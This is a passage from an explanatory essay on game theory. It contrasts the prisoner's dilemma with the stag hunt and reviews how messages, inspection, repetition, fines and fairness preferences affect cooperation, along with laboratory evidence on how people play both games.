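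Sen's games have many players, and so do some of the laboratory coordination experiments surveyed in *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006). In one such game, a relative of the stag hunt, each person's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone in the group makes. Groups of 14 to 16 who could not talk quickly fell to the lowest effort. In a later experiment, players could announce their intended effort, which helped groups reach the highest effort quickly. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failures are probably the exception outside the laboratory, where people can usually talk. They also count Charness's experiment as support for Aumann, but only the version with the order reversed supports him, not the main result.

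### Messages before a prisoner's dilemma

Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to check whether his students kept their promises simply because they had put them in writing. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 70 and S = 10. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only 10% of those promises, and about 8% of the players who received a promise cooperated. Both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairs. People who kept their word in the stag hunt usually broke it when breaking it paid more. Charness did not run this game without messages, so his results can't show whether messages affected cooperation.

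Duffy and Feltovich ran both versions with T = 80, R = 70, P = 40 and S = 10, and players cooperated 22% of the time without messages and 40% with them. About half of the senders who promised to cooperate did so, as did about half of the receivers who got such a promise. When the sender announced that he would defect, only 16% of receivers cooperated. Given how often senders kept their word, receivers who cooperated after a promise would have earned about 20 points more on average by defecting. Each point was a 1% chance of winning a dollar.

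The payoffs may explain some of the difference between Barcelona and Pittsburgh. A player who defected on a cooperator gained 30 points (about 20 cents) in Barcelona and 10 points (10 cents on average) in Pittsburgh. The advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection was also larger in Pittsburgh.

Farrell and Rabin offer a broader explanation. They think many people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes want to cooperate if the other player does, but not otherwise, so their preferences form a stag hunt. A promise is useful to these people if the speaker is one of them. On this reading, talk helps people who are not really playing Game A to recognise each other, but does not make cooperation rational in Game A itself.

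Duffy and Feltovich also compared messages with past actions as predictors of a player's next move. In some sessions, one player in each pair saw what the other had done in the previous round with a different partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this past action matched the next move 72% of the time, compared with 63% for messages. Messages were more accurate in the stag hunt, at 89% compared with 80%.

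### Inspecting each other's preparations

Hunters can also judge each other's plans by their equipment. A man carrying nets is probably after hares, whatever he has said. Kuhle (2026) models this in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*.

1. Each hunter prepares for stag or for hare, without knowing what the other is preparing for.
2. Each looks at the other's gear from a distance and sees it correctly with some probability above one half.
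3. Each decides whether to go ahead or call off the hunt, for example by making a noise that scares away all the animals. The hunt takes place only if both go ahead. Otherwise they return to the first step, and the delay makes whatever they eventually catch worth slightly less.

With inspection alone, both of the original outcomes remain equilibria, because if both hunters always prepare for hare, neither gains by preparing for stag. Kuhle therefore adds a small fixed chance that a hunter prepares for stag by mistake in each attempt.

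Game B's lowest payoff is zero, but the model needs every payoff to be above zero because hunters who call off every hunt get zero. Adding 1 to each payoff fixes this and gives T = 4, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. Suppose Column normally hunts hare but, in 1 attempt out of 100, mistakenly prepares for stag and goes ahead. Row could also hunt hare and get about 3, or he could prepare for stag every time and call off the hunt until he sees stag gear on Column. If Row always sees correctly, he will wait about 100 attempts on average. If each cancelled hunt reduces the eventual payoff by 0.1%, waiting is worth about 4.5 to him, so he should abandon hare. If each one reduces it by 1%, waiting is worth only about 2.5, so he should stay with hare.

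The plan's value also depends on how accurately Row identifies Column's gear. Suppose each cancellation reduces Row's eventual payoff by 0.1%, and he misidentifies the gear 1 time in 100. Half of the gear he identifies as stag gear is then actually hare gear, and the plan is worth about 2.9, slightly less than hunting hare. If he makes only 1 mistake in 1,000, the plan is worth about 4.3.

Kuhle proves that as inspection becomes more accurate and hunters lose less by cancelling, the probability that they hunt stag together approaches 100% in every equilibrium, even when hare is risk dominant. In the population models of Kandori, Mailath, Rob and Young, by contrast, rare mistakes drove everyone towards hare in Game B. The results differ because a hunter who can call off the hunt can ignore his companion's hare preparations and wait for the rare mistake that suits him.

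Kuhle compares the model with earlier ones, such as a 1981 procedure by Kalai in which a player who publicly switches to cooperating can't immediately switch back, so the other player can safely follow. In Kuhle's model, nobody can lead by moving first in this way, because each hunter can change his gear after every cancelled hunt.

The prediction depends on each hunter being able to stop the hunt. If a hunter can instead force it to go ahead without reducing his payoff, a hare hunter who sees stag gear will do so, because he gets T when his companion hunts stag. Aumann's objection rests on the same temptation. Preparing for stag and waiting is therefore no longer safe, and both original outcomes are possible again. If forcing the hunt reduces a hunter's payoff by more than T, stag is again the predicted outcome, but with a smaller reduction, hare can remain an equilibrium.

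Kuhle also assumes that mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. If some people were consistently more inclined to prepare for stag, hunters could learn about each other's inclinations from each cancelled hunt, and a hunter might force the hunt to keep the other from learning his. Kuhle leaves open both this case and whether inspection could sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

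## How repetition, penalties and fairness turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

A promise to cooperate in Game A fails because each player gains 1 by breaking it if the other keeps it. Removing this gain turns the game into a stag hunt, provided that a player still loses by cooperating with a defector. Repeating the game, fining defectors, or a player's dislike of coming out ahead can each remove it.

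### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues with a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement when he gains by it. Hobbes answers that a man who breaks his word and defends doing so "cannot be received into any society" unless its members make a mistake about him. On Skyrms's reading, Hobbes does not dispute the Foole's idea of rational choice but thinks the Foole has misdescribed the game by looking at one round and ignoring the future. Hume makes a similar point when he explains that he would do a service for someone he bears no kindness because he expects one in return and wants to stay on good terms with that person and with others.

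Skyrms gives an exact version of the argument, using a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Skyrms allows only two strategies, the Foole and trigger. The Foole always defects, while a trigger player cooperates until his partner defects and then defects for good.

Two trigger players each get 3 per round, for a total of 7.5, and two Fooles each get 2 per round, for a total of 5. When a Foole meets a trigger player, the Foole gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 7. The trigger player gets 1 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a total of 4.

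| | Column plays trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| **Row always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Against a trigger player, the Foole would now do better by playing trigger himself. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, and playing trigger requires the same confidence as in Game B, 2/3. But a Foole who thinks he is dealing with other Fooles should go on defecting. So should a maximin player, who is sure of at least 5 by always defecting and might get only 4 by playing trigger. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma into the problem of cooperation in the stag hunt, without solving it.

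John Nash had seen part of this half a century earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described the trigger strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

### How likely another round must be

Suppose two people play Game A, and after each round there is a probability d of another. The expected number of further rounds is d/(1 − d).

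If Row defects against a trigger player, he gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1/3. For any prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Below it, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

If Row plays trigger against someone who always defects, he gets 0 instead of 2 in the first round. After that he defects too, so he loses nothing more. Trigger is risk dominant when its advantage against another trigger player, 2d/(1 − d) − 1, is larger than this loss of 2, which happens when d is above 3/5. In general, the threshold is (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

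At a chance of 1/2, between the two thresholds, the game lasts two rounds on average and looks like this:

| | Column plays trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays trigger** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| **Row always defects** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt in which always defecting is risk dominant. In general, the required confidence for Game A is 2(1 − d)/(1 + d).

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Required confidence |
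|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| 3/5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 3/4 | 4 | 29% |
| 9/10 | 10 | 11% |

Longer games require less trust because a trigger player can lose 2 only once, while two trigger players gain more with every round they play. But longer games don't make promises easier to believe. A player who always defects gets 3 more if his partner plays trigger, however likely another round is, so he has a reason to promise cooperation even when he plans to defect. Aumann's objection therefore applies to the repeated game too.

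The equilibrium threshold does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If S in Game A were −10 instead of 0, the equilibrium threshold would still be 1/3, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise from 60% to about 87%. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, measure how risky cooperation is by comparing it with the always-defect equilibrium in this way. In an earlier version of the paper, they object that the usual models of cartels and informal contracts ignore what a player gets when others cheat him. They find that every cooperative equilibrium is risk dominated over a large range of payoffs and chances of continuing.

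### Experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Experimenters create a game without a fixed end by telling the players the chance of another round and then ending the game at random. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 studies, most of them of this kind. The 2,415 players faced 32 combinations of payoffs and chances of another round, including some in which the game always ended after one round. They played several games in a row, usually changing partners between games. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

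| | Trigger not risk dominant | Trigger risk dominant |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 36% | 54% |
| Seventh game | 16% | 56% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 63% |

The gap widened as people gained experience, though only 1,030 of them played a fifteenth game. In an early experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan (1978), each person played only one game under each set of conditions, and repetition had a much weaker effect.

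Below the risk-dominance threshold, the chance of another round made little difference to cooperation. In the seventh game, a chance 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 2 points more cooperation, and by the fifteenth game Dal Bó and Fréchette could not distinguish the effect from zero. Above the threshold, the same increase was associated with about 10 points more cooperation in the seventh game and 17 in the fifteenth. When trigger was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as often as in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Such games are stag hunts in theory, but players usually defected in them.

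The loss from being exploited matters as much as the theory suggests. Very few people cooperated in one experiment where this loss was eight times as large as the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection (R − P), even though the chance of another round was 3/4, well above the 1/2 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either. In two other experiments, the chance of another round was 7/8 and trigger was risk dominant. In the first, the gain from exploiting and the loss from being exploited were each a third of R − P, so the required confidence was about 5%, and 86% of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In the second, the gain was half of R − P and the loss was 3.5 times R − P, so the required confidence was 35%, and only about a third of people cooperated.

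People were also 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though the new partner was probably someone else. This makes sense in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, the previous partner's choice would be useless information.

The tables above allow only two strategies, and people could have used many more. But Dal Bó and Fréchette report that always defecting, trigger and tit for tat accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which researchers had estimated strategies. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies his partner's last move. Against a copy of himself or someone who always defects, he gets what a trigger player gets, so replacing trigger with tit for tat would not change the tables.

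### Fines and promised payments

A fine can have the same effect as repetition in a game that people play only once. Suppose a court fines anyone who defects in Game A by an amount F. This lowers both T and P by F, so the gain from exploiting becomes 1 − F and the loss from being exploited becomes 2 − F. If F is below 1, both are still positive and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If F is above 2, both are negative and cooperating is dominant. Between 1 and 2, the game is a stag hunt. With a fine of 1.5 it looks like this:

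| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3.5 |
| **Row defects** | 3.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The required confidence is 2 − F, which is 50% with a fine of 1.5 and 90% with a fine of 1.1. A fine just high enough to make betrayal unprofitable therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. If the players don't trust each other, both will still defect and pay the fine. With a fine of 1.5, each then gets 0.5 instead of the 2 they would get without a court. If the court catches only some defectors, F is the average fine, so a fine of 3 with half of them caught works like a certain fine of 1.5.

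Suppose instead that the court fines only a player who defects on a cooperator, as it might if it heard complaints only from people who had kept their own side of a bargain. This lowers T and leaves P alone. Any fine above 1 gives the game the two equilibria of a stag hunt, and a fine of 2 turns Game A into Game B exactly. But a player who cooperates with a defector still loses 2, so no fine of this kind, however large, can make cooperating dominant. The required confidence is 2/(F + 1), or 80% with a fine of 1.5. (Above 5, T falls below S, and the encyclopedia's definition no longer counts the game as a stag hunt.)

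The court can do better by giving the fine to the victim. S then rises by F while T falls by F, so the loss from being exploited shrinks to 2 − F. With a payment of 1.5, a player needs to be only 50% confident that the other will cooperate, down from 80%. With any payment above 2, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Players can arrange such payments themselves if someone will enforce them. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) let two people make binding promises to pay each other for cooperating, then had them play a prisoner's dilemma knowing what each had promised. If each player in Game A promises 1.5, the payments cancel out when both cooperate. A lone defector pays 1.5 and keeps 3.5, and a lone cooperator receives 1.5, as if a court had awarded it. In their games, the payments that could support cooperation always made both mutual cooperation and mutual defection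 equilibria. People cooperated much more often when they could make these promises.

When a fine turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, people need to know how far they can trust one another, and a heavy fine can make that harder to learn. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, in *Learning to Cooperate in the Shadow of the Law*, had people play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance decided before each game whether defectors would be fined. The paper compares the players to taxpayers. If fines for evasion are high, people who pay in full may be honest or may only be afraid of the fine, so their neighbours learn little about how they would behave without it and have less to go on in later decisions that depend on trust.

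### Players who dislike being ahead

Even without a court, players who dislike taking advantage of each other can have money payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma and preferences that form a stag hunt, as in Binmore's dollar game. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for such preferences in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). A player's utility is his own money, minus *a* times the amount by which he is behind the other player, minus *b* times the amount by which he is ahead. They assume that *b* is at least 0 and below 1, and that *a* is at least as large as *b*, meaning that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead.

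Suppose the numbers in Game A are dollars. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and is ahead by 5, so his utility is 5 − 5b. Mutual cooperation gives him 4, with nobody ahead. He prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 4 is more than 5 − 5b, which is true when b is above 1/5. In general, b must be above (T − R)/(T − S). A player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing and is behind by 5, so his utility is −5a, and he still prefers to defect on a defector. If b is above 1/5 for both players, they are in a stag hunt. With a at 1 and b at 0.6, for example, the game is:

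| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | −5, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

If b is above 1/5 for only one of them, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

Cooperation is difficult in this stag hunt because, with the payoffs in the table, a player must be at least 7/9, or 78%, confident that the other will cooperate. The dislike of being ahead (b) makes a player want to match a cooperator, but the dislike of being behind (a) makes it worse to cooperate with a defector. Because a is at least as large as b, defection is risk dominant in every stag hunt that these preferences can create from a prisoner's dilemma.

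Fehr and Schmidt chose values of b that fit how people behave in bargaining experiments: 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. With these values, 70% of people would rather cooperate with a cooperator in Game A than exploit him, and in about half of random pairs both players would. But strangers can't see each other's preferences. Even if all of that 70% cooperated, the chance of meeting a cooperator would be 70%, just below the 71% that a player whose b is 0.6 needs and well below the 93% that a player whose b is 0.25 needs. So nobody should cooperate with a stranger, although most people would like to if they were sure the other would too.

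Moving in turn changes this. If Row moves first, he should cooperate even if he is selfish, because 70% of second movers will cooperate in return and he will get 2.8 on average instead of 2. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who moved at the same time.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of these weights from 40 articles. On average, a was 0.47 and b was 0.33. The average b is above the 1/5 that Game A requires, but just below the 1/3 that Skyrms's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 require. In Game A, two average people would each need to be 87% confident that the other will cooperate before cooperating themselves. The estimates also varied widely between people and between studies, and depended on the task used. Fairness is therefore a plausible reason to cooperate,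 but we can't infer from the average b whether two particular people are in a stag hunt.

A player may also care about how much the other gets, without minding who is ahead. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, a player gives weight w to the other's payoff and 1 − w to his own. In Game A, a lone defector values the outcome at 5 − 5w and a lone cooperator values it at 5w. These are the payoffs the players would have if each had promised the other a payment of 5w for cooperating. The game is therefore a stag hunt when w is between 1/5 and 2/5, and above 2/5 players cooperate whatever the other does. Salahshour and Couzin find that such concern can evolve, but they assume that players can see how much others care and settle on the equilibrium they prefer, which removes the trust problem that makes a stag hunt difficult.

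Dislike of being behind can also help cooperation, if players can punish each other. Fehr and Schmidt discuss 12 experiments in which each member of a group decides how much to put into a common fund. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players put in nothing. When Fehr and the economist Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce each other's earnings, about 80% put in everything. On Fehr and Schmidt's theory, someone who hates being behind will pay to bring a free rider down, so others believe the threat of punishment. Everyone contributing nothing is still an equilibrium, but Fehr and Schmidt expect full contribution because it is best for everyone and treats everyone alike. Harsanyi and Selten's similar argument for payoff dominance predicted poorly in stag hunts where players couldn't send messages, but this kind of argument seems to work better when players can punish.

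### Whether most prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts

Few people deal with each other only once, in secret and without any feeling for each other, so some authors conclude that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts. Abram Demski (2020), in *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, lists four reasons to suspect this: the game may be repeated, defectors may get a bad reputation, the players may be able to sign enforceable contracts, or they may know a great deal about each other's thinking. In each case the players can reach a cooperative equilibrium, but no player can do so alone.

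Demski points out that tit for tat makes the hunt unusually safe. A hunter who sees that his companion hasn't turned up can go after hare in the next round. This is why the required confidence in Game A falls to 11% when another round is 90% likely. The effect depends on each player seeing what the other did and having a chance to respond. Someone who cannot tell whether his partner defected, or who will never meet him again, is still in Game A.

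A known last round also undermines cooperation. Suppose two people play exactly ten rounds of Game A. If they could choose only between trigger and always defecting, they would be in a stag hunt, since two trigger players get 40 each and someone who always defects against a trigger player gets 23. But a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 41, because his partner has no later round in which to punish him. A partner who expects this does best to defect from the ninth round on, which gives him 39 instead of the 38 he would get by waiting until the tenth. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first, so two players who know each other to be rational will defect from the start.

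Real players seldom follow the reasoning that far. Nash doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred rounds. Experienced players often cooperate in early rounds and stop near the end, a pattern Dal Bó and Fréchette call a hallmark of games with a known length. Dal Bó (2005) found significantly more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of a fixed length with the same average number of rounds. But a later study of group contributions found no such difference in how much people gave, though giving fell more steeply at the end when the length was fixed. A known end therefore weakens the case for treating a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt, even if cooperation doesn't collapse at once.

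Demski himself objects that a stag hunt is too simple a model of most repeated games. By the folk theorem, if another round is likely enough, almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than he could guarantee himself can be an equilibrium. In Game A, suppose that Row defects every third round, Column always cooperates, and both will defect for good if either departs from this plan. Row then averages 4.33 per round and Column 2.67. Column gets less than if both always cooperated but more than if both always defected, so he does best to accept the plan if another round is at least about 77% likely. The reverse arrangement, with Column defecting every third round, is equally stable.

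| Plan that both players enforce | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Row defects every third round | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| Column defects every third round | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| Both always defect | 2 | 2 |

For each of the first three plans, no other plan would be better for both players. If each player insists on a different one, they can end up punishing each other and getting 2. Demski compares this to two friends who want to meet for a drink but prefer different pubs. Alice gets 20 and Bob gets 10 if they meet at her favourite, and the reverse if they meet at his. If they go to different pubs, each gets 1 or 2. The friends need to agree on where to go as well as trust each other. In a stag hunt, both hunters like the same outcome best, so they don't have this disagreement.

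In Game A, constant cooperation is the obvious fair plan, and two strangers would probably try it first. Demski accepts this but notes that real situations are rarely so symmetrical. When one side has more to lose, or contributes something of a different kind, the players can honestly disagree about what is fair. Demski therefore thinks that most collective action problems are bargaining problems, and that people can usually find a way to enforce a solution once they agree on one.

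Nobody has counted how many real prisoner's dilemmas are stag hunts or pub games. A reviewer of the essay tested five standard examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma, and thought the pub game fitted climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race. Advertising stayed closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the law limits what rival companies may say to each other. An athlete deciding whether to take drugs faced a prisoner's dilemma with an authority that punishes defectors, though the negotiations to set up that authority looked like the pub game. The reviewer gave Demski four out of five, counting the athletes, but a stricter marker would give three, and this is only one person's judgement of five famous cases. In each case the answer depended on whether the players could talk, watch each other and respond, which one can check without knowing what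 most dilemmas are like.

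## What people do when they play the two games

Raising T above R turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the distinction between the games predicts how people play a stranger once without talking, cooperation should drop as T passes R.

### The same people in both games

Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, had the same people play games on both sides of that line. The participants were 541 visitors to a games fair in Barcelona, aged 31 on average, who played on tablets. Each person made between 13 and 18 choices without knowing when the session would end. For every choice, the software randomly picked a new anonymous partner and payoff matrix, and showed the two moves as colours. R was always 10 and P was always 5. T could be any whole number from 5 to 15 and S any whole number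 from 0 to 10, giving 121 different games. Every 40 points earned a ticket in a lottery for €50 shopping vouchers.

| Game | People who cooperated | Average over the equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 29% | 0% |
| Stag hunt | 46% | 50% |
| Chicken | 40% | 50% |
| Concord | 80% | 100% |

Cooperation was 17 percentage points higher in the stag hunts (46%) than in the prisoner's dilemmas, as the theory predicts. But the 46% rate is weaker support for the theory than it looks. In the stable equilibria of a stag hunt, either everyone cooperates or nobody does, and a nearly even split is close to the average of those two outcomes but fits neither.

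It is harder to tell whether cooperation changes abruptly at T = R or gradually around it, because each of the 121 games drew only about 69 choices. The rate for any one game could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a modest step. Individual behaviour is more informative. The researchers used a program to group people who behaved alike, without telling it in advance what kinds of player to look for. They then worked out a rule that fits each of the five groups it found.

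| Group | Share of players | Cooperates when | In the prisoner's dilemma | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least as high as T | Defects | Defects |
| Pessimists | 21% | S is above P | Defects | Defects |
| Optimists | 20% | T is below R | Defects | Cooperates |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Undefined | 12% | About half the time | Either | Either |

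Only the optimists change their move when T rises above R. If everyone followed these rules exactly, 23% of players would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and 43% in the stag hunt, which is close to what happened. So cooperation does seem to jump at the boundary between the two games, but only because one person in five changes their move there.

The pessimists follow the maximin rule. The envious players give up points to avoid ending up behind their partner, and they defect even in many versions of Concord, where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The optimists hunt stag regardless of how confident they need to be that their partner will too, a threshold that ranged from 17% to 83% in these games. They defected in the prisoner's dilemmas, where a team reasoner would have cooperated, so they don't fit Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues' suggestion that they may be team reasoners.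 The trustful players look more like the partners a team reasoner would want.

Players saw the result of each round before the next one, so a few uncooperative partners could have made them less willing to cooperate. Cooperation did fall a little, mostly in the first two or three rounds.

### What changes cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma

When defecting is dominant, it shouldn't matter by how much. Since many people cooperate anyway, economists have asked which payoffs they respond to.

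Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018) pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. She measured temptation as the gain from exploiting divided by T, and risk as the loss from being exploited divided by P. In Game A, temptation is 1/5 and risk is 1. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained them between games with a fixed number of rounds. In a post for the LSE Business Review blog, she concludes that people fail to cooperate mostly out of fear of being the "sucker", and less out of greed.

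Her example is the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If one steals and the other splits, the one who steals takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A finalist whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk, and finalists split surprisingly often. But because P equals S, the game is exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

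The same problem affects some of the pooled data. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the 73 games that people had played once or with changing partners. Seven were not strict prisoner's dilemmas. In some, P equalled S, and two were games of chicken. In another 30, players could have earned at least as much by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating. The table shows how much less people cooperated when the risk index was 0.1 higher, with temptation and the value of cooperation held constant.

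| Games included | Number | Fall in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | 2.6 points |
| Only those with T > R > P > S | 66 | 1.4 points |
| Only those that also have 2R > T + S | 36 | 0.5 points |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With only 36 games left, this is weak evidence that risk doesn't matter, but it means that much of Mengel's result came from games that many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude. Sorting games correctly therefore also matters when researchers pool experiments.

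Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using eight games whose payoffs satisfied both conditions and varied temptation, risk and the value of cooperation separately. Two groups, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 people who do small paid tasks online, played all eight games and learned the results only at the end. Another 1,609 online workers each played one game once. The last three columns show how many cooperated.

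| T, R, P, S | Gain from exploiting | Loss from being exploited | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 90 | 100 | 110 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600, 500, 200, 20 | 100 | 180 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800, 500, 200, 90 | 300 | 110 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 300 | 180 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600, 500, 400, 180 | 100 | 220 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
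| 600, 500, 400, 40 | 100 | 360 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800, 500, 400, 180 | 300 | 220 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 300 | 360 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Lowering S, which raises only the loss from being exploited, reduced average cooperation by less than 3 points in every group. Tripling the gain from exploiting reduced it by about 9 points among the students and 11 among the online workers who saw all eight games. Among those who saw only one game, 55% or 56% cooperated either way. People who see T change from one screen to the next may think they should react to it. A single meeting between strangers is more like seeing only one game, and there the gain from exploiting, which separates the two games, had no visible effect, at least while it stayed positive.

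In all three groups, cooperation did depend on how much better mutual cooperation was than mutual defection. Raising P from 200 to 400 cut the difference between R and P from 300 to 100, and cooperation fell by 5 to 10 points. Raising P also doubled the loss from being exploited, but lowering S had only a weak effect, which suggests that this loss was not why cooperation fell. On the dominance argument, the difference between R and P should matter least, because no player acting alone can choose between those outcomes.

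The players also guessed how likely the other was to cooperate. Those certain that the other would cooperate were an estimated 43 to 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those certain that the other would not. This guess affects the best move for a stag hunter but not for a player with the preferences of Game A, so the finding fits Farrell and Rabin's idea that many people who play a prisoner's dilemma for modest sums want to cooperate if the other player does. The finding doesn't prove that idea, because people may also assume that others will do whatever they have decided to do themselves. The people who played one game mostly expected the other player to choose the move labelled A on the screen, whatever the payoffs.

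*Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) reports that average cooperation rises gradually with the ratio of benefit to cost. This may happen because the ratio passes more people's individual thresholds for cooperating, or because each person becomes slightly more likely to cooperate. Each participant faced only one ratio, so the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

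The Nottingham students' choices provide a little evidence here, because each student played all eight games. A quarter always defected, 8% always cooperated, and the other two thirds did some of each. But between games that differed only in the temptation index, 31% of the students at least once cooperated at the higher T and defected at the lower one, so if people have thresholds, they apply them loosely.

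### What strangers do in a stag hunt

In the stag hunt, theory allows almost any rate of cooperation between strangers, and experimenters have observed a similarly wide range. Dal Bó and colleagues collected the raw data from eight experiments in which people played without exchanging messages and changed partners between rounds. By the eighth round, the share hunting stag ranged from 0% to 100% across the 90 sessions. In the early experiments, one team concluded that people always fail to coordinate, while another found that people hunted stag more often than not.

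The 970 participants had mostly faced the same kind of game. Hare was risk dominant in 14 of the 18 sets of conditions, and the required confidence was between 67% and 80% in 13 of the 18. Behaviour still varied a great deal within that range. Where the required confidence was 80%, people hunted stag more in experiments where the same two players could expect to meet more often. So differences in how often "strangers" met again probably explain part of the disagreement between the early studies.

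Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with students at Brown University to cover a wider range of payoffs. Each of 70 students saw sixteen stag hunts on one screen and chose a move in each. They did this for fifteen periods, with a new partner each period. R was always 90 and P always 60, while T was 25, 45, 65 or 85 and S was 10, 20, 30 or 40. At the end, the computer picked one game from one period, and students earned 35 cents for each point they scored in it. Each cell below gives the required confidence, followed by the percentage of students who hunted stag in the first and last periods.

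| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 80%: 60 → 50 | 86%: 51 → 21 | 89%: 39 → 11 | 91%: 40 → 9 |
| **T = 65** | 44%: 73 → 84 | 55%: 56 → 36 | 62%: 47 → 20 | 67%: 44 → 10 |
| **T = 45** | 31%: 84 → 96 | 40%: 74 → 80 | 47%: 59 → 40 | 53%: 43 → 19 |
| **T = 25** | 24%: 84 → 97 | 32%: 81 → 96 | 38%: 73 → 91 | 43%: 63 → 57 |

Averaged over all sixteen games, 61% of players hunted stag in the first period and 51% in the last. Every game has an equilibrium in which both players get 90, yet a majority hunted stag in only seven of the games in the last period, so payoff dominance fails as a prediction.

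Risk dominance predicts behavior better. In the half of the games where stag was risk dominant, an average of 80% of players hunted stag in the last period, compared with 22% in the other half. But it isn't a reliable guide to a single game. With T at 45 and S at 20, stag was risk dominant, yet only 40% hunted it. With T at 85 and S at 40, hunting stag was worthwhile only if a player was at least 80% confident that the other would too. Half still hunted stag, perhaps because doing so alone lost a player only 20 points.

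The size of stag's basin of attraction predicts more than either criterion because it varies by degrees. In the last period, stag became more common as its basin grew, mostly after the basin passed one half. Dal Bó and Fréchette had found the same pattern in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

The table also allows a rough test of the population models, in which stag spreads if, and only if, the share of players hunting it starts above the required confidence. Going by the averages, this prediction holds in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, stag started above that level but declined, and in each a player who hunted stag alone lost at least 30 points. The students seem to have been warier than the models assume.

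Averages also hide the differences between sessions, which are the best evidence that a stag hunt has two stable outcomes. Dal Bó and colleagues ran four sessions of this experiment. With T at 25 and S at 10, more than 90% of the students in one session came to hunt stag, and in another fewer than 20% did. The payoffs, the instructions and the university were the same. Similar groups should not differ this much in a game with one stable outcome.

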